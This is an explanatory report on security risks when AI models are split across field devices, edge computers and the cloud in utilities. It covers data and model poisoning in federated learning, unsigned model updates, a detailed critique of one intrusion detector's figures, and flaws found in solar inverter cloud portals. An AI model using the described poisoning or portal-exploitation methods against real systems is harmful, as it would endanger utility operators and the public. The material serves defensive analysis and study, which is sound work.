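# Security risks of AI systems that span devices, edge computers and the cloud in critical infrastructure

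## Sensors, edge computers and cloud models: the system and its interfaces

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. These services rely on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Industrial controllers, or programmable logic controllers (PLCs), do much of this work. They are rugged computers that run pumps, valves, breakers or machines. Operators used to keep such equipment isolated or work it by hand, but they now connect it and operate it remotely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) that this gives attackers more targets.

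Operators are also adding AI, mostly simple predictive models. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, describes where it runs. Sensors supply training data. Some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, and site-wide systems use stored readings to predict which machine will need repair. Large language models are mostly used on the business side.

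The work is usually divided among three tiers, which *TriCloudEdge* (2026) calls the far edge (highly constrained devices), the edge and the cloud. An edge computer is a gateway or server near the equipment that processes data locally and exchanges data and models with the cloud. When field devices, edge computers and cloud servers run as one system, engineers call it an edge-cloud continuum. Its parts connect through application programming interfaces (APIs), which one program uses to request data or an action from another. Many of these APIs lie on a trust boundary, where data or commands pass between computers with different owners or different levels of protection. An API on a trust boundary needs some rule about which callers to admit.

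### A vibration reading on its way up

Scottish Water, which runs 1,800 wastewater treatment plants, fitted 17 of its largest with this kind of monitoring. Siemens' *Digital Transformation of Scottish Infrastructure* is the vendor's account of its own installation, so its reported savings deserve some caution, but it describes the wiring clearly. The most important machines are screw pumps, which remove water from sludge, and the plant may flood if one fails.

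Sensors on the pump's gearbox and screw connect by cable to a module in the controller, which can sample the vibration up to 46,000 times a second. The cable has no API and no caller to authenticate, and its only protection is whatever limits physical access to the pump. Other sensors use radio. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a pump sensor that takes 6,664 samples a second and sends them to a gateway over Bluetooth. This makes the first hop an interface that anyone within range can try to connect to.

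The edge computer next collects the data from the controller through OPC UA, a standard protocol for industrial data. Gupta and Yao (2024), in *Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, place the first trust boundary here, between field devices and the edge. In a well-run plant, only the edge computer is allowed to request this data. But most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, and integrators often switch off the security features of newer protocols to simplify installation or keep old equipment working. On such a network, any connected machine can request the data. Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the component did.

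The edge computer then runs a Fourier transform, which breaks the vibration into its component frequencies. A misaligned motor and gearbox, for instance, produce a peak at twice the normal rotation frequency. Only the results go on to Siemens' cloud, through a router on the mobile network. This hop crosses the second of Gupta and Yao's boundaries, and it also takes the data out of the utility's premises and into another company's computers. (Scottish Water's aerator motors skip the edge computer: their sensors reach the cloud directly through a wireless router.)

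Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026) describe checks that can guard this link in more detail in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*. They built a similar pipeline on Amazon's cloud. Their gateway sends its messages by MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol, over an encrypted connection that requires a certificate from both ends. The gateway, the machine's initial setup and the cloud service that files the data each have separate credentials, so a thief who takes one set does not get the others.

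In Scotland, maintenance staff use a dashboard that combines readings from many machines, and a notification tells them how to respond to an anomaly. This limits the effect of a false reading, because a person has to act on it. Other plants remove this human step. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes edge servers whose models adjust process settings in real time.

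### The model's way down

The AI that rates Scottish Water's motors runs in the vendor's cloud. In many other systems, the model is sent to the plant, and Boadu and colleagues document each step of such a deployment. They trained a classifier on 48,755 labelled readings from simulated engines and uploaded the 6.1-megabyte result to cloud storage. A script then registered it as a new version and assigned it to a group of devices. The gateway, a rented cloud server used in place of a device on a factory floor, downloaded the files with temporary credentials, verified their integrity and started the new component. Their design would send retrained weights through the same channel, but they did not run the retraining loop.

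The model crosses the same boundaries as the reading but in the opposite direction, which is the one that worries OT engineers. CISA describes OT networks as mostly pushing data out and keeping inbound connections to a minimum. The gateway in this design technically follows that rule because it opens the connection itself, but it still receives a package from outside, and in this case the package held a program as well as a model. Anyone able to publish a new version in the cloud account could therefore run code at the plant. An integrity check at the gateway would not catch this if it only compared the file with the copy in the cloud. For that reason, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators in July 2026 to sign models and configuration files digitally and to verify the signature before loading them.

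### Why the work is split

For the pump, the main reason is bandwidth. One sensor taking 46,000 two-byte samples a second produces about eight gigabytes a day. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) reports that sending raw high-frequency vibration data to the cloud is often infeasible because of bandwidth, energy use and delay. Boadu and colleagues cut the traffic for 200 readings from 63.6 to 7.2 kilobytes by forwarding only alerts and averages.

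Latency, the delay before an answer arrives, gets more attention but matters less here. Boadu and colleagues measured 0.09 milliseconds for a local decision and 23.1 milliseconds for a round trip to the cloud. The cloud figure covers only the acknowledgement of a message, and both ends were inside Amazon's network, so the delay at a real plant would be longer. Even a much longer delay would be acceptable for a screw pump whose faults show up weeks before it fails. Electrical protection needs faster responses. Help Net Security notes that the standard for substations allows some messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end, so the cloud round trip is too slow for them even under these favourable test conditions.

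Local processing also keeps working when the connection drops. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a dairy pilot plant whose valve monitor was built partly for this reason. Raw process data can also stay on site.

Limited computing power at the edge also restricts which models can run there. Boadu and colleagues gave their gateway two processors and two gigabytes of memory, and chose a compact set of decision trees over the larger neural networks common in this field. Training needs far more computing power than running a model. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of edge AI security, that initial training often needs more than edge devices can supply. They suggest training centrally and then fine-tuning on each site's private data.

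### Three meanings of "parameter"

The word "parameter" causes a good deal of confusion, because engineers use it for three different things.

An attacker can change a value in an API request. For example, when the edge computer reports to the cloud, its request gives the pump number, the time and the vibration strength. If someone changes the strength from 8 millimetres per second to 3, the cloud records one false reading. If someone changes the pump number, the cloud can store a faulty pump's reading under a healthy one. The damage is limited to that message unless the stored data is later used for training.

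It can also be a setting, meaning a configuration value of a device or service. On Scottish Water's aerators, the warning threshold is 4.5 millimetres per second and the alarm threshold is 7.1. When staff ran the aerators slowly to save energy, vibration kept exceeding the alarm threshold, and the utility went back to full speed. Suppose the pump had the same thresholds and somebody changed the alarm threshold to 71. The dashboard would still show accurate readings, but no alarm would sound below 71, so a person would have to notice the number. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives a similar example, in which a safety alarm for pressure is changed from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

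Finally, it can be a model weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. If a neural network checks the pump for faults, its weights determine how much each frequency counts towards "fault". If an attacker shrinks the weights for the misalignment peak, the model will output "normal" for a misaligned pump, even though the readings are correct and the threshold is unchanged. This is the hardest of the three changes to spot because nobody checks weights by eye. One altered file may also go to every site.

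Gupta and Yao warn that attackers may use the APIs of the device-edge-cloud continuum to "tamper with the parameters", which could refer to messages, settings or models. The repair depends on which was changed. An operator can discard a false message or restore a setting from backup, but has to reinstall a known good copy of a bad model or retrain it.

### Checking the caller and the message

Authentication is "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", in one definition from NIST, the US standards institute. Authorisation is the permission that an identified caller has to use a particular resource. A system can authenticate a caller correctly and still authorise too much. For example, a contractor with a genuine account and permission to service pump 3 may find that the API also lets him change the settings of pump 4. Integrity means that nobody has altered data without authority,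 and NIST's *data integrity* entry covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. Stored data need particular attention in AI systems because a model may learn from readings that are years old.

Encryption keeps a message confidential, while signing attaches a cryptographic proof that lets the receiver check the message's integrity and authenticate its sender. Many products combine the two, and Help Net Security reports that operators often treat them as the same. CISA prefers that operators sign broadly and encrypt selectively, because a pump's vibration level is rarely secret but a forged command to the pump is dangerous.

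Neither technique shows that a reading is true. Suppose an intruder controls the edge computer at the pumping station. The computer holds a valid certificate, so its false readings are encrypted and signed, and they pass every check at the other end. The signature proves which machine sent the reading and that nobody changed it on the way. Confirming that the pump really vibrated that way takes other evidence, such as a second sensor or an engineer checking the pump by hand.

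Three further terms describe how far a danger has progressed. A flaw is a weakness in a product's design, code or configuration, such as an update service that accepts unsigned models. In a demonstration, researchers show on a test bench or in a simulation that an attack works. Known exploitation means evidence that real attackers have used a flaw. Each is a stronger claim than the one before, and security news tends to blur them. The absence of known exploitation is weak evidence that a flaw has not been used. According to CISA, OT systems often keep minimal logs, and a utility without records could suffer an intrusion and never find out.

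### Training across many sites

Central training requires the sites to send their data somewhere. Federated learning avoids this. A central server sends the same starting model to every site, each site trains it on its own readings, and only the changed weights or weight updates travel back. The server combines them into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round. In the version that Gupta and Yao set out, the combination is a weighted average:

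m = Σ (N_i / N) × m_i

m_i is the model from site i, N_i is the number of samples that site trained on, N is the total number of samples across all sites, and Σ is the sum over the sites. The server computes this sum separately for each weight.

For example, three pumping stations with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 samples might return values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 for one model weight. The new shared value is the average weighted by sample count, 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.52. If the smallest station returns 5.40 instead of 0.40, the average almost doubles to 1.02, although that station has only a tenth of the data. A station could also misreport its sample count. If the server relies on the count each site reports, the same station could report 91,000 samples instead of 1,000 and make up 91% of the average. Robust aggregation methods, which replace the plain average, limit the influence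 of a few false updates.

Sending a false update is one form of model poisoning, which means corrupting the weights or weight updates directly. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model trains on, and it can happen without federated learning, for example through false readings in an ordinary cloud archive. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of faulty sensor data that train a quality-control model to pass defective products. Wingarz and colleagues point out that federated learning makes data poisoning harder to detect, because it protects the sites' data by keeping the server from seeing it. They judge targeted model poisoning more damaging than data poisoning but also harder to carry out, since the attacker must control a participating site's training and have the computing power to craft the update. Targeted data poisoning can be hard to notice because it may spoil the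 model's recognition of a single kind of fault, such as a worn bearing, while overall accuracy stays about the same.

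## Gupta and Yao's 2024 warning and the detector they tested

Gupta and Yao are computer scientists at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Most of their 2024 paper is about intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for signs of an attack, and how to train them faster. The warning about APIs takes up three sentences in their review of earlier work. It makes four claims:

- Attackers can exploit the APIs of field devices, edge computers and the central cloud.
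- Through those APIs they tamper with parameters or inject malicious scripts.
- Operators then end up with badly trained models and lost data.
- Devices differ so much that robust defences are hard to design.

Gupta and Yao present these claims as background and tested none of them.

Gupta and Yao do not make clear whether the parameters that attackers tamper with are model weights, values in API requests or device settings. Elsewhere in the paper, the word usually means model weights. For example, they describe edge computers and the cloud exchanging parameters during training, and they count neural network parameters among the data streams that need protection. But in a sentence about APIs and scripts, a security engineer would more naturally take the word to mean a value in an API request or a device's settings.

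The choice affects whether bad training follows. Changing an alarm threshold may never affect training, and changing a model's weight harms other models only if engineers build them from the damaged one, as they do in federated learning and in the detector that Gupta and Yao propose. "Loss of data" is also vague, since it could mean deletion or theft.

Gupta and Yao also argue that encryption does not solve the problem, because attackers can corrupt data they cannot read, and a model may then train on it. But most current protocols also check whether data was altered in transit, so corrupted data is more likely to come from a compromised machine at one end of the connection.

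### The source behind the warning

The three sentences have one reference, after the claim about device variety. It is to Yang, Lee and colleagues (2022). *A Design and Application of Municipal Service Platform Based on Cloud-Edge Collaboration* describes how they built self-service terminals for the city government of Zhangzhou, China, so that residents could handle business such as traffic fines and medical insurance claims in one place.

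Yang and colleagues warn that developers may expose too much data through APIs, and that attackers can impersonate a legitimate user where authentication is imperfect. They also say that developing common security functions for large numbers of different edge devices is a great challenge. Many devices lack the storage and computing power for the cryptography required for authentication, and extra security features make the software more complex and more likely to fail.

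So the reference supports the claim about device variety and part of the claim about APIs. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who reads confidential data without changing anything, and they do not mention script injection or corrupted training. Gupta and Yao may have meant the reference to cover only device variety, but in that case their claims about tampering and corrupted training have no source.

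Even the supported claims rest on what Yang and colleagues learned as developers. Their experiments measured delay, bandwidth and throughput, and included no attacks. Their terminal runs Windows 10 on an Intel i7 processor, so it poorly represents the weak devices they worry about. It would have been better for testing the training claim, because the terminals regularly upload pictures and video that the cloud uses to train its models. Anyone who controlled a terminal could in principle feed false examples into that training, but Yang and colleagues do not discuss this.

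Pakmehr, Aßmuth and colleagues (2023) come closer to supporting the missing part in *Security Challenges for Cloud or Fog computing-Based AI Applications*. They describe both data poisoning and tampering with a trained model's weights. They also point out that when an edge device adapts a general model to its own site, it uses data gathered "without any supervision by experts". Their list of API dangers, taken from OWASP, a software security organisation, includes injection. But their paper is an overview and has no experiments either.

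### How the detector works

To address the risks they warn about, Gupta and Yao propose monitoring traffic between tiers for anything unusual, using a method they call the Synthesized Learning System. Gateways at the trust boundaries record metadata about each flow (one exchange between two machines), such as the number of bytes each side sent, the addresses and the time between packets. The detector does not read the contents.

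Each edge computer trains a small neural network on the flows from its own area. The network squeezes the features of a flow through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild them at the other end. Engineers call this design an autoencoder. It learns to rebuild normal traffic well, and it does badly on traffic unlike anything it has learned. The size of the mistake is the root mean square error:

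RMSE = √( (1/d) × Σ (x_j − x̂_j)² )

Here x_j is the flow's j-th feature, x̂_j is the rebuilt value, and d is the number of features. The detector flags any flow whose error exceeds a threshold that Gupta and Yao set by experiment.

Suppose a pumping station's edge computer sends a short report to the cloud every minute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the report has a size of 0.20 and a time gap of 0.50. The network rebuilds these as 0.21 and 0.48, an error of about 0.016. Then an intruder uses the same connection to copy the station's archive. This traffic has a size of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05, which the network rebuilds as 0.45 and 0.35, an error of about 0.38. Any threshold between the two errors would catch the copying.

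The cloud's model is larger and takes longer to train from a random start. Gupta and Yao shorten the training by assembling the cloud model from layers of the trained edge models. They tracked how each layer's weights changed during training, found that the early layers changed most, and concluded that these contribute most to learning. They then tried combinations of layers from two edge models. The best combinations settled after about 3 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 20 for a cloud model trained from scratch. The assembled model finishes its training on data from the cloud's own area, especially data that no edge model has seen.

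A practical advantage of the design is that the edge computers train only small models, whereas in federated learning each one usually trains the full model.

### Training times

Gupta and Yao used three public datasets: BoT-IoT, TON-IoT and UNSW-NB15, which holds general network traffic. None comes from a working utility. According to *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, the makers of BoT-IoT used virtual machines to imitate five devices, including a smart refrigerator and a thermostat. TON-IoT is more relevant, since *Intelligent defense at the edge* describes it as a simulation of a full modern factory environment. Each edge model received between 6,000 and 10,000 flows, and a fifth of those were held back for testing.

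An edge model with four layers took about 125 seconds to train. The larger models took much longer:

| Model | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer cloud model, from scratch | 1 h 24 min 30 s | not given |
| 12-layer assembled model | 1 h 2 min | 98.1% (pooled from nine test results) |
| 8-layer federated model | 43 min 46 s | 98.3% |
| 12-layer federated model | 1 h 12 min 58 s | 97.5% |

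Gupta and Yao stress that the assembled model beat a considerably smaller one trained from scratch. The assembled model has more layers but fewer weights to train, 27,275 against 31,521. Both models also ran for 100 epochs, so this comparison does not measure the method's main advantage, which is that it needs fewer epochs. A cleaner test used two ten-layer cloud models of equal width and 20,000 flows. The assembled model converged in 31 seconds and the one trained from scratch in 44, a saving of about 30%. These times leave out the time spent on the edge models, which is fair if the plant needs them anyway.

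The case against federated learning is weaker. With 12 layers, federated training took 18% longer than the assembled model. But the 8-layer federated model was faster than both and at least as accurate, and Gupta and Yao do not show why a plant would need 12 layers. Their times leave out communication delays, which would count against federated learning because it exchanges weights in each of its 40 to 50 rounds. Even so, their measurements do not support their conclusion that the gains over federated learning are similar to the gains of up to 40% over separate models. The assembled model took only 15% less time than the 12-layer federated model.

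### Checking the detection figures

Gupta and Yao report a precision of 96.5%, meaning that 96.5% of alarms were real attacks. They report that the detector caught 98.6% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.64% of normal flows. These figures do not match their own results table. Its nine rows add up to 1,019 attacks caught, 47 attacks missed, 24 false alarms and 2,590 normal flows passed correctly, which gives:

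- Precision: 1,019 / (1,019 + 24) = 97.7%
- Detection rate: 1,019 / (1,019 + 47) = 95.6%
- False alarm rate: 24 / (24 + 2,590) = 0.92%

Averaging the nine rows instead of pooling them gives 98.2%, 94.9% and 0.85%, which does not match the reported figures either. Precision is slightly better than reported, but the detector missed 47 of the 1,066 attacks, about three times the roughly 15 it would have missed at the reported rate.

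The errors are also uneven, with three of the nine rows accounting for 45 of the 47 missed attacks. In one of those three, the detector missed 17 of 97 attacks. A single row, with a false-alarm rate of 5.1%, produced 19 of the 24 false alarms. Gupta and Yao number the rows but do not name the dataset or attack behind each, so readers cannot tell which attacks the detector missed. Accuracy by row ranges from 94.5% to 100%, but their conclusion gives a range of 96.9% to 99.5%. The conclusion's range also appears in the abstract of *Securing Critical Infrastructure Through Innovative Use Of Merged Hierarchical Deep Neural Networks* (Gupta, 2021), which presented an earlier version of the method.

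The false alarm rate applies to every normal flow, so on a network with a million normal flows a day, 0.92% means about 9,200 false alarms, or one every nine seconds. The reported 0.64% would still mean 6,400. If each of the 9,200 took five minutes to check, the utility would need about 96 people working eight-hour shifts. Operators can group related alarms, which would cut the work considerably. But a plant whose traffic resembled the worst row would get about 51,000 false alarms a day.

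Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Attacks made up 29% of the test flows, far more than a utility would normally see. If the million normal flows came with 1,000 attack flows, the detector would catch about 956 of them but raise roughly 10,100 alarms in total. Its precision would fall from 97.7% to about 9%.

### What the experiment left out

Gupta and Yao write that their system protects data flows against both known and unknown attacks, but they tested the models only on recorded datasets, using ordinary computers and rented cloud processors. The test included no field device, gateway or working API, so they never tried the kind of attack they warn about.

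They also deliberately chose intrusions that alter a flow's metadata, which tampering through an API may not do. A message with a falsified vibration reading can have the same length, timing and destination as a genuine one, so its flow would look ordinary to the detector. The detector might still help by catching the original break-in, or a malicious script that starts contacting unfamiliar addresses, but this would not tell the operator that the reading was false.

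The other gap is that Gupta and Yao did not test their detector against poisoned training data, although they raise poisoning as a weakness of federated learning. They expect to retrain their models often, because new data keeps arriving from the plant. An intruder already on the network could shift its traffic gradually, so that each retrained model accepts slightly more of it as normal. Pakmehr and colleagues warn that small changes of this sort can undermine anomaly detection.

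Their way of building the cloud model may make it more exposed than federated learning would. Federated learning mixes a bad site's weights with those of the other sites, which dilutes them somewhat, while their method puts a layer from a bad edge model into the cloud model unchanged. The final round of training in the cloud might correct that layer, but only a test could show whether it does.

### Later detectors across edge and cloud

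Researchers have since tested several things that Gupta and Yao did not, including how a detector performs on traffic from a different network. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small detectors on one industrial dataset and ran them on two others without retraining. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and equal 1 for a perfect detector, were about 0.97 on the original dataset, 0.18 to 0.28 on the second and 0.09 to 0.13 on the third.

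The third dataset came from an industrial control test bed where 7.3% of the traffic was attacks. A decision tree, one of the detectors tested, caught 97.6% of them, but only 7.2% of its alarms were real, about the same share as picking flows at random would give. Hakim and colleagues traced the failure largely to network ports, the numbers that direct traffic to a particular service. The tree's strongest sign of an attack was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic it trained on but in less than 0.5% of the attack traffic in the other two datasets.

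This matters for Gupta and Yao because their test flows came from the same datasets as their training flows. In *A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection*, Reddy and Kumar (2026) argue that high scores in this field often reflect simple data and repetitive attacks. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Security Audit of IoT Device Networks* notes that studies using TON-IoT often split and prepare the data differently.

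Retraining a detector on data from the network where it will be used can help. When Hakim and colleagues retrained the decision tree with 14,805 labelled samples from the second network, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. But one of the neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data they tried, and a utility may not have thousands of labelled attacks from its own network.

Networks also change over time. Simioni, Viegas and colleagues (2024) report in *An Energy-efficient Intrusion Detection Offloading Based on DNN for Edge Computing* that existing detectors quickly lose accuracy, while updating them can take weeks or months because people have to label new traffic. Their design runs the first part of a neural network on the edge device and sends a flow to the cloud only when that part cannot classify it with enough confidence. If the full network's confidence is also too low,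 the system leaves the flow unclassified. On a year of traffic totalling more than seven terabytes, the edge device sent about 10% of events to the cloud and cut its energy use and processing to as little as 1%. In *Performance Analysis of AI-Driven Security Models in the Cloud-Edge Continuum*, Al-Rubaye and Aral (2025) instead train and update models on a central server and distribute them to the edge, which makes the security of the update channel more important.

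*In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to Gupta and Yao's detector on real equipment. The researchers put autoencoders on a radio network of small Raspberry Pi computers. Their attacks tampered with a setting that controls where devices send their messages. This was visible because rerouted messages arrive with different delays and change the message counts.

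They set each threshold at the average error on normal traffic plus k standard deviations, trying values of k from 1 to 4. The best federated F1 scores at the three routers were 0.90, 0.79 and 0.44, while a centrally trained version scored 0.90, 0.74 and 0.59. The two approaches performed equally well at the first router but not at the third, where about 70% of the federated detector's alarms were false, although Chaudhary and colleagues call them nearly identical. Federated training sent 378 kilobytes over five hours instead of 4.5 megabytes. Federated training also lost accuracy in *Federated transfer learning for rare attack class detection*, where a central model reached 95.1% on industrial data and plain federated averaging reached 92.0%. Recall, the detection rate, was 80.0% for the central model and 76.1% for federated averaging.

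In *Cybersecurity in Edge Computing*, Sazid and Abbas (2026) trained a federated detector while some of the participating sites were hostile, which is the kind of test Gupta and Yao's design most needs. Their server uses a similarity score to compare the directions of the sites' updates, and judges each site's reliability, before it combines the updates. They report that the detector tolerated the hostile sites well on three public datasets. Gupta and Yao could add a similar check before they copy layers into the cloud model, although layers trained separately on different traffic may be harder to compare than updates that start from the same shared model.

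Researchers agree less about where a detector should run. In *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026) score each type of model by its demands on computing power, memory and response time. A simple statistical classifier gets the best possible score on every tier, and a neural network scores badly at the edge. Nawasra and Abualkibash recommend running the neural network in the cloud, but it also falls in the "low feasibility" band there because their example gives it the same demand scores on every tier. Measurements are more useful than these scores. In *Hybrid Edge–Cloud Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Nasar and Abu Kausar (2026) split the work between edge and cloud and cut the average delay by 37% compared with the cloud alone, with 98.7% accuracy on a single dataset.

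Some designs now also use language models. In *Think Fast* (2025), small detectors on an edge gateway reach up to 98% accuracy. The gateway sends a summary of its processor load, memory, delay and energy use to a large language model, which helps explain the attack. Each request takes under 1.5 seconds and uses less than 1.2 kilobytes. But the design gives the gateway another outside API to protect, and an intruder who controlled the gateway could send the language model false figures.

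## Solar power portals: settings and scripts through a vendor's cloud

Gupta and Yao warned about tampering and malicious scripts but did not test an API. Researchers have since found flaws that allow both in the cloud services that manage home and business solar power. A solar inverter converts the direct current from the panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study by the cybersecurity company Forescout, explains how inverters connect to their manufacturers.

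Most inverters connect to the internet through a small communication dongle, by Wi-Fi, mobile network or cable. The dongle sends readings to the manufacturer's cloud, often by MQTT, the protocol that Boadu and colleagues used for their gateway. The cloud stores the readings and displays them on a website and in a phone app. If an owner taps "off" in the app, the request goes to the cloud's API, which passes the command to the inverter. Manufacturers also send software updates through the cloud. According to the slides for Forescout's *SUN:DOWN*, nobody should be able to reach an inverter directly from the internet, so the cloud is the main way to reach one.

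How much an intruder can change depends on which interface they reach. *Advanced Persistent Threats on Consumer Energy Resources in Decentralized Energy Systems* (Bao, Chau and colleagues, 2025) ranks these interfaces by the harm an intruder could do. A monitoring API shows output and allows little direct harm. An energy management API can change the operating mode or cap the power. The installer's interface can change the protection settings, and an intruder who loosened them could keep an attack going for longer.

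Home solar systems produce 5 to 15 kilowatts, business systems often around 100, and solar farms at least 1,000. Utilities often run solar farms from their own control centres instead of a manufacturer's cloud. About 97% of US installations are on homes, but solar farms produce most of the world's solar power.

### What Forescout found

Forescout examined six of the ten largest inverter makers: Huawei, Sungrow, Ginlong Solis, Growatt, GoodWe and SMA. Together they had about three quarters of the world market in 2022. The researchers found 46 new flaws: 30 in Growatt's products, 15 in Sungrow's and one in SMA's. They found nothing significant at the other three, but they had little time for each vendor and no test accounts for some, so the numbers do not show which vendor is safest.

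SMA's portal accepted any file where it expected a picture, and the server would then run that file. Sungrow built the same login details into the software of all its dongles. The dongles accepted firmware (the device's built-in software) without checking who had made it, and Sungrow's Android app ignored warnings that a server might be an impostor. Forescout combined two of the Sungrow flaws to take remote control of inverters in its own tests.

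Forescout also catalogued 93 earlier flaws in solar products from 34 vendors, about 80% of them of high or critical severity. It found 38% in monitoring devices, 25% in cloud services and 15% in the inverters themselves. This split may partly reflect where researchers look, since a website is easier to test than an inverter.

Attackers regularly use six of these earlier flaws, all in products from Contec and APsystems, against decoy devices that researchers put online. In 2024 attackers hijacked 800 Contec monitoring devices at Japanese solar sites, although they did not try to disrupt the power. The same year a group called Just Evil claimed to have opened the dashboards of 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, including two hospitals, on Sungrow's cloud portal. According to a public report, the group had stolen the login details with malware on customers' computers or phones,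 so it did not need a flaw in the portal. pv magazine (2026) calls a later attack in Poland the first massive one on Europe's solar infrastructure.

### The Growatt portal

CISA's *Growatt Cloud Applications*, an advisory numbered ICSA-25-105-04 and published in April 2025, lists all 30 Growatt flaws. It rates them on CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Severity (CVSS version 4) |
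|---|---|---|
| Records opened by changing an identifier | 26 | 6.9 for 25 of them, 8.7 for one |
| Script stored in a text field | 2 | 8.7 and 9.3 |
| Any file accepted in place of a picture | 1 | 9.3 |
| Outside control of a configuration setting | 1 | 6.9 |

The script flaws are examples of cross-site scripting. Growatt's portal let users name their solar installation, for example "Garage roof", but it also accepted and stored code entered as a name. When somebody opened a page that displayed the name, their browser ran the code as part of Growatt's website. The script could steal login details or act with that person's permissions. The second flaw let an attacker place code in other people's pages without logging in. Growatt could have prevented both flaws by checking the text on its server, but some of its checks ran only in the sender's browser, where the sender could bypass them.

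Such a script runs in a person's browser and does not alter the inverter's software. Gupta and Yao's phrase "inject malicious scripts" could describe this attack, but it could also mean running code on an edge computer, which requires different defences.

The 26 identifier flaws are failures of authorisation. The portal looked up a record by the username or device number in the request, without checking whether the caller had any right to it. At least 22 of them did not even require a login. Engineers call this kind of flaw an insecure direct object reference, and it matches the first meaning of "parameter", a value in an API request. (Siemens Industrial Edge, a platform for factories, also had an authorisation flaw.)

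Most of these flaws only exposed information, such as email addresses, serial numbers and the electricity use of car chargers, but some let an attacker take over someone else's account by changing its registered email address, or move another owner's devices into the attacker's account. Growatt customers can also manage smart lights, plugs and car chargers through the same service, so an intruder could reach those too.

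The last kind of flaw comes closest to Gupta and Yao's warning about parameters. Without logging in, an attacker could send configuration settings to a device and possibly switch it on or off. But Forescout lists this flaw among those affecting electric car chargers, with physical damage as a possible result, so it is not evidence that a stranger could change an inverter's settings directly. In the inverter attack Forescout describes, the attacker first takes over the owner's account and then uses the owner's controls.

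Forescout cautions that flaws in cloud portals alone do not automatically give an attacker full control of inverters, but it says a hijacked Growatt account is enough to turn an inverter on or off and change its configuration. Both can be true if the account has fewer powers than the installer's interface. The account would still be enough to cut solar output.

The severity scores are a poor guide to these dangers. The settings flaw scores only 6.9, although it is the flaw that most directly reaches physical equipment. CISA rated all 30 flaws as having no effect on other systems, so the scores leave out any harm to the grid. The 9.3 for the second script flaw is probably a little high, because it is the score for an attack that needs no action by a user, and the script runs only when somebody opens the page.

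### How long the fixes took

Forescout reached a contact at Growatt through a customer support address and sent the details on 27 November 2024. Growatt fixed some of the flaws on 27 February 2025 and the rest on 13 March, 106 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *More Solar System Vulnerabilities Expose Power Grids to Hacking* reported that most were still unfixed in late February. Forescout describes the process as slow and much less collaborative than with Sungrow and SMA, which also fixed all the flaws reported to them.

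The flaws may have been open for much longer. Another researcher, Vangelis Stykas, said he found many similar flaws in Growatt's APIs in 2022 and never received an answer. Forescout could not determine whether any of them were the same flaws.

CISA lists versions 3.6.0 and earlier as affected, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-30512* (2025), a database record for the settings flaw, lists only versions below 3.6.0. The difference matters little because customers do not choose the version of a cloud portal, and Growatt fixed it for everyone at once. Sungrow's customers, by contrast, had to install new firmware on their dongles, and some probably never will.

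CISA had received no reports of exploitation, but Growatt holds most of the records that could reveal misuse of the portal. CISA's general advice in the same advisory, such as putting devices behind firewalls, would not have helped much, because an inverter behind a firewall still takes commands from the vendor's cloud. Forescout adds that a web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests to a website, cannot catch identifier flaws. A request for someone else's record looks normal, so developers have to build the ownership check into the portal.

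### Could these flaws corrupt a model?

Neither *SUN:DOWN* nor the advisory mentions a trained model or training data. Any effect on a model that forecasts solar output is therefore inference.

The inference is reasonable, since a vendor's archive of readings from many roofs would make useful training data. But the damage would probably differ from what Gupta and Yao describe. If an attacker turns off an inverter at noon, it produces nothing and the cloud correctly records zero. A model trained on that reading might learn that sunny days sometimes bring no power. If the cloud also records that the inverter was off, engineers can leave those hours out of the training data.

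Falsifying the readings would require more access. None of the advisory's 30 descriptions mentions changing stored readings, although an attacker running code on Growatt's servers could presumably do it.

### From rooftops to the grid

An attacker who switched off a great many home inverters at the same moment could disturb a power grid, though one inverter is far too small to do so. Electra's *Resilience at the Edge* describes the older grid as a handful of control centres overseeing a few thousand assets. Australia alone now has more than 4.2 million rooftop solar systems.

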